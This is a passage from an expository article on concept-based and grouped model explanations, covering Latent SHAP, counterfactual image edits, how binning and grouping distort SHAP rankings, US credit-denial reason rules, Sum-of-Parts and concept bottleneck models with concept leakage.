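3. It builds a reference collection by mixing the low-level features of the explained input and the background sample in the same way. The results are inputs that the model can process, so the method can record both their concept values and the model's outputs.
4. It compares each mixed list with the concept values of every input in the reference collection, and averages the model's outputs on those inputs, giving more weight to similar ones.
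5. It uses the averages as if they were the model's outputs for the mixed lists, and calculates the attributions as SHAP would.

The estimate for a list of concept values v is

f̂(v) = Σⱼ wⱼ f(xⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(π(v, c(xⱼ))) / Σₖ exp(π(v, c(xₖ)))

where π is a measure of similarity like the one in LIME. Since π lies between 0 and 1, the most similar input can have at most e times, or about 2.7 times, the weight of the least similar one. If an analyst applies the published formula literally, very different inputs keep a considerable influence on the estimate.

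If the method instead used only exact matches, its estimate would, with enough data, approach the average output within the preimage. For a count of 1 in the late-payment model, that average is 20 if half of the applicants with one kind of lateness are late on cards, and 15 if three quarters are. The average is the best prediction of the output, but it does not measure the effect of changing the concept.

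### The tests of Latent SHAP

The first test used an artificial problem with eight features. A classifier learned to predict whether the sum of the first four was greater than the sum of the last four, with 98.2% accuracy. Bitton and colleagues used the eight principal components of the data as "concepts," which describe the same points along different axes. Because they kept all eight, they could convert any list of concept values back to the original features. They ran ordinary SHAP with this inverse to get reference attributions, then checked whether Latent SHAP could match them without the inverse.

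The researchers measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of attributions are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. With 200 background samples, similarity averaged 0.93 over 500 test cases. They then added random noise to the concept values to imitate an imperfect concept detector. With more than 100 background samples and noise of up to about 15% of each concept's standard deviation, similarity was between 0.9 and 0.78, and it fell further with more noise. A simpler method, which calculated attributions for the original features and converted them to concept attributions, did very poorly.

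The test shows that averaging can approximate an inverse when one exists. It does not measure many-to-one loss, because every preimage contains exactly one input. Dropping some components would have created larger preimages, but it would also have removed the inverse that supplied the reference answers. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so attributions of 1 and 2 match reference values of 10 and 20 perfectly. The score would not show whether the influence of dissimilar inputs had shrunk every attribution.

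The second test did involve a many-to-one map. It used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. One network predicted the label "attractive" from the pixels, and a second predicted the other 39 labels, which served as concepts. No reference attributions were available, so Bitton and colleagues inspected individual explanations and compared the overall attributions with correlations in the data. For example, Latent SHAP gave a positive attribution to heavy makeup, which is positively correlated with the label "attractive," and a negative attribution to being male, which is negatively correlated with it.

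This agreement is weak evidence because the correlations describe how people labeled the photographs, not how the classifier uses the concepts. A method that averages outputs over similar faces will also tend to reproduce correlations whether or not the classifier responds to the concept. Individual explanations also changed with the size of the background sample. In one, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important concept with 50 background samples but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

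### When a concept gets credit for its company

Averaging can mislead. Suppose the files in the late-payment example also record whether an applicant's account is overdrawn, and the model ignores this. Among applicants with an overdrawn account, 80% are late on the mortgage, compared with 20% of the others. Half of each group is late on cards. The average score is 5 + 24 = 29 for the first group and 5 + 6 = 11 for the second. An explanation based on these averages would attribute 18 points to an overdrawn account, although changing that entry in anyone's file would leave the score the same.

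Adding late mortgage payments to the list of concepts solves the problem if the method compares only applicants who match exactly on both. The method then attributes no effect to the overdrawn account. But exact matches are rare with 39 concepts, and comparing applicants who are only similar leaves some of the error. Matching also can't correct for a concept that is missing from the list.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a possible case of this in the CelebA faces, in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025). They edited photographs of only young faces and compared the results with TCAV, a popular method that learns a concept's direction in a network's activations from labeled examples. A TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the score of a class. The edits instead measure how often a visible change turns "not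 attractive" into "attractive."

| Change to faces classified as "not attractive" | TCAV score, women | Label flipped, women | TCAV score, men | Label flipped, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.977 | 0.3% |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 8.5% | 0.011 | 21.4% |

A concept can have both a high TCAV score and a low flip rate, since it could raise the class score slightly in almost every image without changing many labels. It is harder to explain why removing arched eyebrows flipped more labels than adding them. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV picked up other concepts that tend to accompany arched eyebrows, whereas the edits were meant to change only the eyebrows.

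### Generating a realistic input

Edits like these require a generator, a network that produces an image with the requested concepts. Bjøru and colleagues write this as x = α(z, w), where x is the image, z holds the concepts and w holds everything else, such as the background. If w contains all that the concepts leave out, the image can be recovered from z and w together, though not from z alone. The analyst keeps w fixed, changes one concept and runs the model on the new image. The answer is specific to the original input. For example, a second kind of lateness would add 30 points for an applicant who is late only on cards, but 10 for one who is late only on the mortgage.

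De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020) combined such generators with Shapley values before Latent SHAP appeared, in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*. For each mixed list of concepts, they generated an input and ran the model on it. They checked the method on images of simple shapes, using a rule that counted white pixels in the top half of the image. The method correctly gave most of the attribution to the shape's vertical position and size, and little to its type and orientation. They also explained a CelebA attractiveness classifier, and included an "unlabelled" entry for everything the named concepts did not cover. Latent SHAP has no such entry, so its readers cannot see how much the list of concepts leaves out.

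Later work uses more capable generators:

- UnCLE, which *Beyond Attribution* (2024) introduces, uses large pre-trained models to change whole concepts, and passes the results to LIME, SHAP and two other explanation methods.
- OCCAM, by Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), has a multimodal language model name the things in a photograph. Other models then locate each one, remove it and paint in a plausible background, and the drop in the classifier's confidence becomes the attribution.
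- C-VCE, which Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, edits a face when the user switches a concept on or off, and restricts the changes to the relevant parts of the image.

OCCAM replaces LIME's gray patch with a more natural painted background. To rule out this background as the cause of the drops, Russo and colleagues compared the original and edited images using a standard measure of how far two collections of images differ. The differences were very small, but the measure compares whole collections, so it cannot show that every edit was clean. OCCAM is also limited to removing things that occupy a place in the image, so it can delete a beak but not youth or a sepia tone.

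Oueslati and colleagues explain that searching for the smallest pixel change that produces the desired output fails because neural networks are sensitive to tiny, often invisible changes. The search tends to find an image that looks the same to a person but gets a different output. Similarly, a search aimed at changing the output of a smile detector would find a face that the detector classifies as smiling but a person does not. A generator trained on real images makes such results less likely because it keeps the edited image close to what real photographs look like.

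### Edits that change more than one concept

A generator learns from images in which concepts occur together, so using it to edit one concept may change others too. De Mijolla and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits, where their generator could not fully separate stroke thickness from the size of the hole inside a digit, and they note that this can corrupt the explanation. Bjøru and colleagues checked only by eye whether each edit changed just one concept.

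Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals and matched positive controls*, trained a generator of skin images with seven adjustable concepts from a checklist that doctors use to recognize melanoma. To measure how much adjusting one concept changed the others, they turned up one at a time and had a separately trained network rate all seven in the resulting images. Turning up pigmentation raised the rating for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the rating for a bluish-white veil by 7.2. Only four of the seven controls affected their own concept more than any other control did.

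Rahman and colleagues tested whether edits this imprecise could still identify what a classifier uses by training classifiers to detect one known concept each. Their first attempt failed the test they had set in advance. Veils were so rare in the data that the "veil" classifier had mostly learned other concepts that accompany veils. The researchers then trained 16 new classifiers on pairs of images that differed strongly in one concept and hardly at all in the other six. The edits identified the right concept for all 16, and TCAV for 11.

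A method without edits also got all 16 right. It related the classifiers' outputs on real images to the concepts in those images, so like Latent SHAP it relied on association. But the matched pairs had removed most of the correlation between concepts, and that correlation is what misleads such a method. On six melanoma classifiers trained on ordinary images, the two approaches gave conflicting results. The association method ranked visible blood vessels first and gave a negative weight to signs that part of the lesion had faded. The edits showed almost no average effect for blood vessels and a clearly positive one for fading.

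The edits could also mislead. When Rahman and colleagues separated the changes within each edit, they found that more visible blood vessels did raise the melanoma score, but the edits had also weakened other concepts, which lowered the score and hid part of the effect. They could not explain the disagreement over fading, and its positive effect did not carry over consistently to classifiers trained on a second dataset. The result for pigmentation was more robust. Increasing pigmentation raised the score of all 15 classifiers trained on the first dataset and all six trained on the second, and the response was about four times as strong as in classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels.

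## How do the choices of bins, categories and groups change the reasons reported?

Some concepts are easy to compute, such as an age band from an age, or "credit history" from several columns about past loans. But there are many ways to draw the bands and form the groups, and the choice can change which reasons an explanation reports. Sokol and Flach showed this for the bins that LIME uses, and explanations based on Shapley values have the same weakness.

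### One prediction, two explanations

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how bins and categories affect SHAP. They used two sets of 2018 survey data on people in Virginia. The first has eight features for 46,144 people and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The second has 16 features for 25,524 people and is used to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. SHAP then ranked the features by the absolute size of their attributions.

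For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature. The researchers then divided age into 12 bins of equal width and replaced the person's age with the median age in its bin. Age fell to fifth place, although the model had not changed. The paper gives two figures for the weight of age before binning, 0.99 and −0.59, and both are larger in size than the weight afterwards, 0.37. The explanations before and after binning added up to the same negative prediction.

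The ranking changed because SHAP was explaining the model and the binning step together. Let τ be the rule that replaces an age with the median of its bin and leaves the other features as they are. SHAP ran the model f on τ(x) instead of x, so its attributions describe the combined function f(τ(x)). They add up to the difference between f(τ(x)) and the average output, and f(τ(x)) can differ from the model's actual output f(x).

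Grouping ages into bins can make an effect disappear from the explanation. Suppose a lender's model adds 20 points of risk for applicants under 25 and otherwise ignores age. Five applicants are 22, 28, 30, 45 and 55 years old. Age adds 4 points on average, so the 22-year-old's attribution for age is 20 − 4 = 16. An analyst then sorts the applicants into "under 40" and "40 and over" and replaces each age with its bin's median, 28 or 50. The model adds no points at either age, so the attribution for age is now zero for all five applicants, although the model still adds 20 points to the 22-year-old's real score.

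Binning can also make an unusual value look ordinary. Hwang and colleagues imagine a 30-year-old applicant in a dataset where the other three people are 40, 40 and 50. An age of 30 stands out, but a bin for ages under 50 holds three of the four people. SHAP compares a person with others in the data, so there is little difference to measure when most of them fall into the same bin.

### Choosing bins to hide a feature

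A company could use this effect to mislead an auditor. In the scenario Hwang and colleagues studied, the auditor can run the model but receives only data the company has already prepared. They kept the model fixed and had a program search for bins that made age look unimportant. They measured fidelity as the share of people for whom the attributions still added up to the model's original yes-or-no prediction, and required the chosen bins to score at least as high as bins of equal width.

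The program's bins lowered the rank of age more than equal-width bins did in most settings. Fidelity, the share of explanations whose attributions add up to the right class, ranged from 88.6% with two bins to 94.6% with seven in the income data, and from 94.4% to 97.4% in the insurance data. With two bins, about one income explanation in nine therefore added up to the wrong class. This measure is lenient because it checks only the class. If the 22-year-old above would have been rejected anyway, an explanation that hides the 20 points would still count as faithful.

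Merging racial categories had a similar effect. When Hwang and colleagues put White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another, the importance of race fell sharply in both datasets, and almost to zero in the insurance data. Fidelity was about 98% in both. The researchers suspect that being White was a strong signal for the model, and that merging the categories weakened it.

They state that the model stayed fixed in all these tests, although they say in one passage about the search that the model was trained on the binned data. They recommend that audits also cover a company's data preparation. Comparing explanations before and after binning would expose the trick, but the auditor in their scenario could not do this without the original ages.

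### Retraining on the new categories

In separate tests, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each set of bins or categories. With more bins, age became more important on average and was the top feature for more people. Where age had been the top feature before binning, it often fell three to five places. For some people, its rank changed by as much as 20 places. The income data has only eight features, so the ranking must have counted categories of the same feature separately.

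For race, they compared the original four categories with versions that separated one group from everyone else. Race had a lower average attribution in every two-category version. When the categories were "Asian" and "everyone else," race was the top feature for far fewer people, but its average attribution among those few was higher than with the original categories. A feature with a low average attribution can therefore still have a strong effect on a small group.

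These results do not show that any explanation was wrong. A model that receives only "Asian" or "everyone else" cannot use the race column to treat Black and White people differently, so a lower attribution for race may describe it correctly. The model may still treat them differently through other features correlated with race. The tests with a fixed model are better evidence that bins can mislead, because the explanation changed without any change to the model. All the results come from one state and one type of model, and the researchers did not examine age and race together.

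### Adding attributions or merging features

An analyst can also leave the features unchanged and add up their attributions, as Pyreal does for yes-or-no columns and Hwang and colleagues did for race. Adding preserves the total, but the group's sum generally differs from the attribution it would get if treated as a single feature.

Suppose a model outputs 1 only when features A, B and C are all present. Whatever order the features are added in, the last one changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the values for A and B add up to 2/3. If A and B are instead added together as one unit, there are only two orders, and the unit comes last in one of them, so its Shapley value is 1/2.

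The difference comes from the orders A, C, B and B, C, A. In both, a member of the group comes last and gets the credit, but neither order is possible if A and B enter together.

Merging can also increase a group's share. If the output is 1 when at least two of the three features are present, each feature again has a Shapley value of 1/3. Merging A and B gives their group all the credit, because A and B together are enough to produce the output and C alone has no effect.

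| The output is 1 when | A, B and C separately | A and B added | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are present | 1/3 each | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| At least two are present | 1/3 each | 2/3 | 1 |

The individual attributions are the same in both rows, so no formula can recover the merged value from them, and the analyst has to run a new calculation. The new one takes less computation, because four groups form only 16 sets, while 20 features form about a million.

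The two methods can disagree only when an interaction involves at least two features in the group and at least one outside it. This is because the predictions v(S) in the Shapley formula can always be written as a sum of terms, each of which takes effect only when certain features are all present. If a term requires k features inside the group and m outside it, adding gives the group k/(k + m) of that term, while merging gives it 1/(1 + m). These shares are equal if k is 1 or m is 0.

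Adding the scores of separate columns can give a very different result from merging the columns before scoring them. Suppose a loan decision depends on an all-or-nothing combination of nine columns about credit history and one about income. Adding attributes 90% of the decision to credit history, while merging attributes 50%. If the lender had stored the same credit history in a single column, both methods would have given 50%. Adding therefore makes a topic look more important when a database divides it into more columns that interact with the rest.

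### Owen values

Merging features into a group does not show how much each one contributed. Owen values calculate these individual contributions by averaging a feature's added effect over only those orders of adding features in which the members of each group are added one after another.

If A and B form a group and C is on its own, only four orders keep A and B together: A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B; and C, B, A. When all three features are needed, the one that comes last gets all the credit. C comes last in two of these orders and A and B in one each, so the Owen values are 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C. The Owen values within a group always add up to the Shapley value the group would get if it were merged into a single feature.

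Adding the Shapley values of features that share a label gives their total credit when each feature can enter separately. Merging the features gives the group's contribution when they enter together, and Owen values divide that contribution among the members. Merging suits columns that can't vary separately, such as the yes-or-no columns for a person's neighborhood. The case for individual attributions is stronger for late card payments and late mortgage payments, because an applicant can clear them separately.

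### Groups that overlap

Adding runs into another difficulty when a feature belongs to several groups, because its attribution then counts more than once. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, faced this problem with genes, which can take part in several biological pathways. Their "group rescale rule" first adds up the attributions in each group and puts any leftover features in a residual group. If the groups overlap, it then multiplies every group's sum by the same factor, so that the results again add up to the total:

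group attribution = group sum × (sum over all features / sum over all groups)

The paper prints this fraction upside down, but only the version given here preserves the total. If the groups do not overlap, the factor is 1 and the rule is simple addition.

Suppose two groups share a feature with an attribution of 6. The first group also contains a feature with an attribution of 4, and the second contains one with 2. A third group contains only a different feature, with an attribution of 6. The four features add up to 18, but the group sums are 10, 8 and 6, which add up to 24 because the shared feature is counted twice. The rule multiplies each sum by 3/4, giving 7.5, 6 and 4.5. The third group loses a quarter of its attribution even though it shares no features with the others.

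The rule specifies how to distribute a fixed total over groups that share members. It does not measure what would happen if a whole pathway were absent. Chen and colleagues applied it to networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from gene activity, and found earlier medical studies that linked several of the top-ranked pathways to these diseases. This makes the rankings plausible, but the model may not rely on a pathway even if it is involved in the disease.

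### Effects that cancel out

Adding up the effects within a group can also hide them entirely. Suppose an applicant's high card balance adds 10 points of risk and a long record of repaid loans subtracts 10. Under the heading "credit history," the two add up to zero, the same total as a group the model ignores. Merging the two features does not help, because in a model that adds up points the merged value is also zero. The applicant could lower the risk score by paying off the card, but the explanation does not show this.

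An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting increases and decreases separately, here as +10 and −10. Adding up absolute values instead gives the group an importance of 20. That figure shows that the group matters but not in which direction, and the attributions no longer add up to the prediction.

### Reasons for credit denials in the United States

All these choices matter when a lender has to give a few reasons for a decision made by a model with many inputs. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for turning down an applicant. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the rule's text as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

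The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons, but says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason.

The commentary accepts several ways to select reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. For a model that adds up points, a shortfall against all applicants is the same size as the factor's Shapley value. Comparing with those who only just passed changes the reference group, and this can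 change the order of the reasons. In this example, a higher score is better:

| | Payment history | Length of residence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 30 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 55 | 25 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 35 | 25 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the main reason is payment history, with a shortfall of 25 points, versus 15 for residence. When the applicant is compared only with those who just passed, the main reason is residence, with a shortfall of 15 points, versus 5 for payment history.

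Grouping can also change the order of the reasons. Suppose another model adds these points of risk for a rejected applicant: +12 for a short time in the current job, +8 for missed card payments, +7 for a high card balance, +6 for recent loan applications and −10 for a long record of repaid loans.

| How the lender groups the entries | Reasons, in order |
|---|---|
| No groups | Time in job (+12), missed card payments (+8), card balance (+7), loan applications (+6) |
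| Missed card payments and card balance together | Card use (+15), time in job (+12), loan applications (+6) |
| All four credit entries together | Time in job (+12), credit record (+11) |

Every row describes the same decision. The commentary does not specify how many inputs may share one reason, so the ban on leaving out a principal reason is weaker when the lender can choose what counts as one factor.

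### The rules in late 2026

In a circular on artificial intelligence and complex credit models, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately and specifically identify the real ones, and said that overly broad or vague reasons would break the law. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with an earlier one on complex algorithms and dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the official commentary.

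The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026) removed liability for neutral policies with unequal effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programs for disadvantaged groups. These changes took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. They did not change the section on reasons for denial or its commentary. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued in October to challenge the three changes, but their lawsuit does not address that section or its commentary either. Lenders therefore still had to give specific principal reasons for denials in late 2026.

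The amended commentary also allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lender that used SHAP to check its model for this could miss a violation if the bins hid the effect of age.

### What a list of reasons can omit

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary allows it to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." Most applicants could guess that the period was too short, but "number of accounts" could mean too many or too few.

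A list also does not show how reasons combine. If a model rejects people only when three conditions are all present, correcting any one of them would reverse the decision. But an applicant who reads three separate reasons may think all three need correcting.

Some factors are outputs of other models. Chen and colleagues simulated a bank that used a fraud score and a credit score, each from a separate model, to predict whether homeowners would repay a line of credit. An explanation of the bank's model alone showed that both scores were extremely important, but not what had determined them. The researchers then divided each score's attribution among that score's inputs. For example, if late payments account for three quarters of the difference between an applicant's credit score and a comparison applicant's, they receive three quarters of the credit score's attribution. This showed that the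 fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. The method is exact if all the models are linear, and approximate otherwise. It also requires the companies that own the models to cooperate, though they do not have to share the models.

US law already requires lenders to disclose some of this information. According to the commentary, when a lender bases a denial on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors behind the score, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries. These factors do not replace the lender's own reasons for the denial.

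An accurate reason can also hide what a factor stands for. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice listing "rental history" would not show whether this had happened.

Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors. This will let an applicant find a wrong entry that a list of four reasons would have left out. But the data alone will not show which entries mattered most, so the applicant will still need the lender's reasons.

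## Can a model be built so that its grouped explanation is exact?

The explanations described so far are made after the model is finished. A developer can instead build a model that computes its output from the groups or concepts named in its explanation. The explanation then reproduces the output exactly because it is part of the calculation. But the new model may be less accurate than the one it replaces, and a reader may still misunderstand what its concepts contain.

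### Two features that matter only together

Suppose a model outputs 1 when features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. For an input with both features, an explanation could assign separate contributions, a and b, to A and B, or a single contribution of 1 to the pair. To test either explanation, an analyst starts with no features, inserts some, and compares the change in output with the contributions of whatever is now present.

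| Inserted | Change in output | Separate contributions predict | One contribution for the pair predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | a | 0 |
| B | 0 | b | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | a + b | 1 |

The insertion error is the absolute difference between the change and the prediction. For separate contributions, the errors in the four rows add up to

|a| + |b| + |1 − a − b| ≥ |a + b + (1 − a − b)| = 1

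because a sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum. No choice of a and b can bring the total below 1. The Shapley values, ½ each, have a total error of exactly 1, and so does an explanation that gives both features nothing. The single contribution for the pair has no error.

The same limit can reduce a model's accuracy. If a model adds a function of A alone to a function of B alone, its outputs for "both" and "neither" must have the same sum as its outputs for "only A" and "only B", but the correct sums are 1 and 0. When all four combinations are equally common, the best model of this kind explains only two thirds of the variance, while a model that processes A and B as a group can be exact. The group keeps both values and lets the model combine them, whereas a count of late payments merges different inputs.

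### How many groups are enough?

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, extend this argument to larger models. They study models that output a sum of contributions, each computed from one group of features:

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) h(x_Gᵢ)

Here x_Gᵢ is the part of the input in group Gᵢ, h makes a prediction from it, and θᵢ(x) is the group's weight. The contribution αᵢ is the weight times the prediction. When an analyst inserts a set of features S, the insertion error is

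|f\*(x_S) − f\*(0) − Σ αᵢ|

where f\* is the function the model should reproduce, x_S is the input with every feature outside S set to zero, and the sum includes only groups that lie entirely within S.

The theorem about single features concerns a sum of two overlapping products. It gives a lower bound, computed by linear programming, on the total insertion error of any set of single-feature contributions. In the smallest example, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ with all three features equal to 1, the total error is at least 2. An explanation reaches this minimum by giving x₂ a contribution of 1 and the other two features 0.

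You and colleagues calculated the bound for up to 20 features and conjecture that it grows exponentially. The bound applies to the total error over every possible set of inserted features. The average error per set falls because the number of sets doubles with each new feature, while their fitted curve rises by at most about 22%. With 18 features, even an explanation that assigns zero to every feature has a total error of only 128 across 262,144 sets.

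Scoring each feature separately produces larger errors when the analyst removes features from the full input instead. For a product of 20 features, removing any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0, and no assignment of separate scores can match that pattern. The fitted curve for this "deletion error" implies an average error of about 0.18 per set of removed features.

Groups can eliminate both errors. For a function that is a sum of products, You and colleagues prove that one group for each distinct set of features in the products is enough. Each group's contribution is the total value of the products that contain exactly its features. If any of those features is missing, the products become zero and the group's contribution is removed too. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

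The theorem does not provide a way to find the groups or guarantee that there will be few of them. A function of 20 yes-or-no features can involve more than a million different sets, and an exact list that long would be useless to a reader.

### How Sum-of-Parts works

The method itself converts an existing model into one that adds up predictions from groups. It has three parts:

1. The group generator scores the features of each input and selects up to 20 groups, each containing the 20% of features with the highest scores for that group. The features are patches of an image, or words and pieces of words in a text.
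2. The backbone is the original model, which the researchers freeze so that training does not change it. It runs once for each group, with everything outside the group blanked out, and returns a prediction yᵢ.
3. The group selector gives each group a score cᵢ between 0 and 1. Many scores are exactly 0, which keeps the explanation short.

The output is c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₘyₘ. Training adjusts the generator and selector using only the correct outputs, so nobody has to specify the groups. Suppose the selector gives two groups in a photograph scores of 0.75 and 0.25, and the backbone rates the class "beagle" at 8 for the first group and 4 for the second. The output is 7, with 6 from the first group and 1 from the second. These are the numbers the model added, so the explanation has perfect fidelity.

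### The accuracy given up

You et al. tested the method on classifying photographs (ImageNet-S), estimating two properties of the universe from simulated maps of matter (CosmoGrid), and judging whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct (MultiRC).

They compared Sum-of-Parts with FRESH and BagNet, two earlier models built from parts of the input, and with attribution methods such as LIME. To turn an attribution method into a model, they kept the 20% of features it scored highest and ran the backbone on that single group.

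| Model | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified backbone | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| SHAP, converted | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| LIME, converted | 32.7% | 0.049 | 47.5% |
| RISE, converted | 73.2% | 0.036 | 36.6% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | – | – |
| FRESH | 53.7% | – | 38.6% |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error among the explainable models on the first two tasks and tied with RISE, another attribution method, on the third. But its accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than the unmodified backbone's on photographs and about 5 points lower on text, and its squared error on the maps was nearly three times as high.

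The comparison with converted methods also favors Sum-of-Parts because it could combine 20 groups, while each converted method had only one. On ImageNet-S, its accuracy stopped improving at five groups, and its error rate was 6 points higher with two groups than with five. That would put its two-group error rate at about 33%, the same as LIME's with one group and worse than SHAP's with one. Much of its advantage may therefore come from using several groups rather than from choosing better ones.

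### What the exact sum leaves unexplained

The guarantee covers the rebuilt model, not the original. Because the backbone is 17 points more accurate, it must be right and the rebuilt model wrong on at least 17% of the photographs. On those photographs, an explanation of the rebuilt model's answer can't account for the backbone's. An organization that wants exact explanations of its decisions therefore has to make those decisions with the rebuilt model and accept the additional errors.

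The steps before the sum also remain hard to interpret. The backbone that turns each group into a prediction is the same neural network as before. The generator processes the whole image before it selects any patches, so the selection could reveal the answer, for instance if it always picked the top left corner for beagles. To check for this, You and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the class from the positions of the selected patches alone. It was right 0.10% of the time, which is chance for 1,000 classes, compared with 13.4% for groups from FullGrad, a converted attribution method.

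A group of pixels also has no name, so a reader who knows that a group contributed 6 points to "beagle" still can't tell whether the ears' shape or the coat's color mattered. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar problem with a red sports car.

In the cosmology task, the researchers themselves labeled regions below the mean density "voids" and regions more than three standard deviations above it "clusters." On average, voids contributed 50.7% to estimates of the density of matter and 41.5% to estimates of how unevenly it is distributed. The model's sum is exact, but these averages also depend on the researchers' thresholds and group together voids of all shapes and sizes.

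### Concept bottleneck models

Another approach starts with the names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one network g to predict a list of named concepts from the input, and a second network f to predict the output from that list:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The model that advised Blackjack players in the experiment by Furby and colleagues worked this way. Koh and colleagues used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. They also used 112 attributes, such as wing color, to identify 200 species of birds from photographs.

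They compared three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing the output error plus the concept error multiplied by a weight λ.

| Model | X-rays, root-mean-square error | Birds, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
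| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The bird task favored concepts because the researchers gave all birds of a species the same attributes.

Users can also change a concept's predicted value directly. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the predicted x-ray concepts with their true values, the model's error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

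The model computes its output from the concept scores alone, so any two images with the same scores get the same output. The scores therefore meet the condition for grouping without loss. The concept names may not meet it, because a score can contain more information than its name suggests.

### How information leaks into a concept

Suppose a developer rebuilds the late-payment model with a single concept, "late on cards," expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Training could produce these scores:

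| Late on cards | Late on the mortgage | Concept score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 30 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 40 |

After rounding, the concept is correct for every applicant. But the four different scores also encode whether an applicant is late on the mortgage, so the final step can compute every risk score exactly. The true concept would explain only 10% of their variance. An applicant who reads "late on cards: 0.9" cannot tell that most of the 40 points come from the mortgage. This is another example of concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young."

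In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) detected leakage by limiting models of the knee x-rays to one concept at a time. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to their 0.42 with all ten, so their concept scores must have carried other information from the x-ray. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those of the predictor given the true value.

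But separate training does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5," using handwritten digits that included neither. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even. The correct label for both concepts was always "no," so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores were probabilities that varied with each digit's appearance, and the second network could use that variation.

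Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another test, the output depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999. Adding an unnamed third score did not reliably remove the information about the missing concept from the two named scores.

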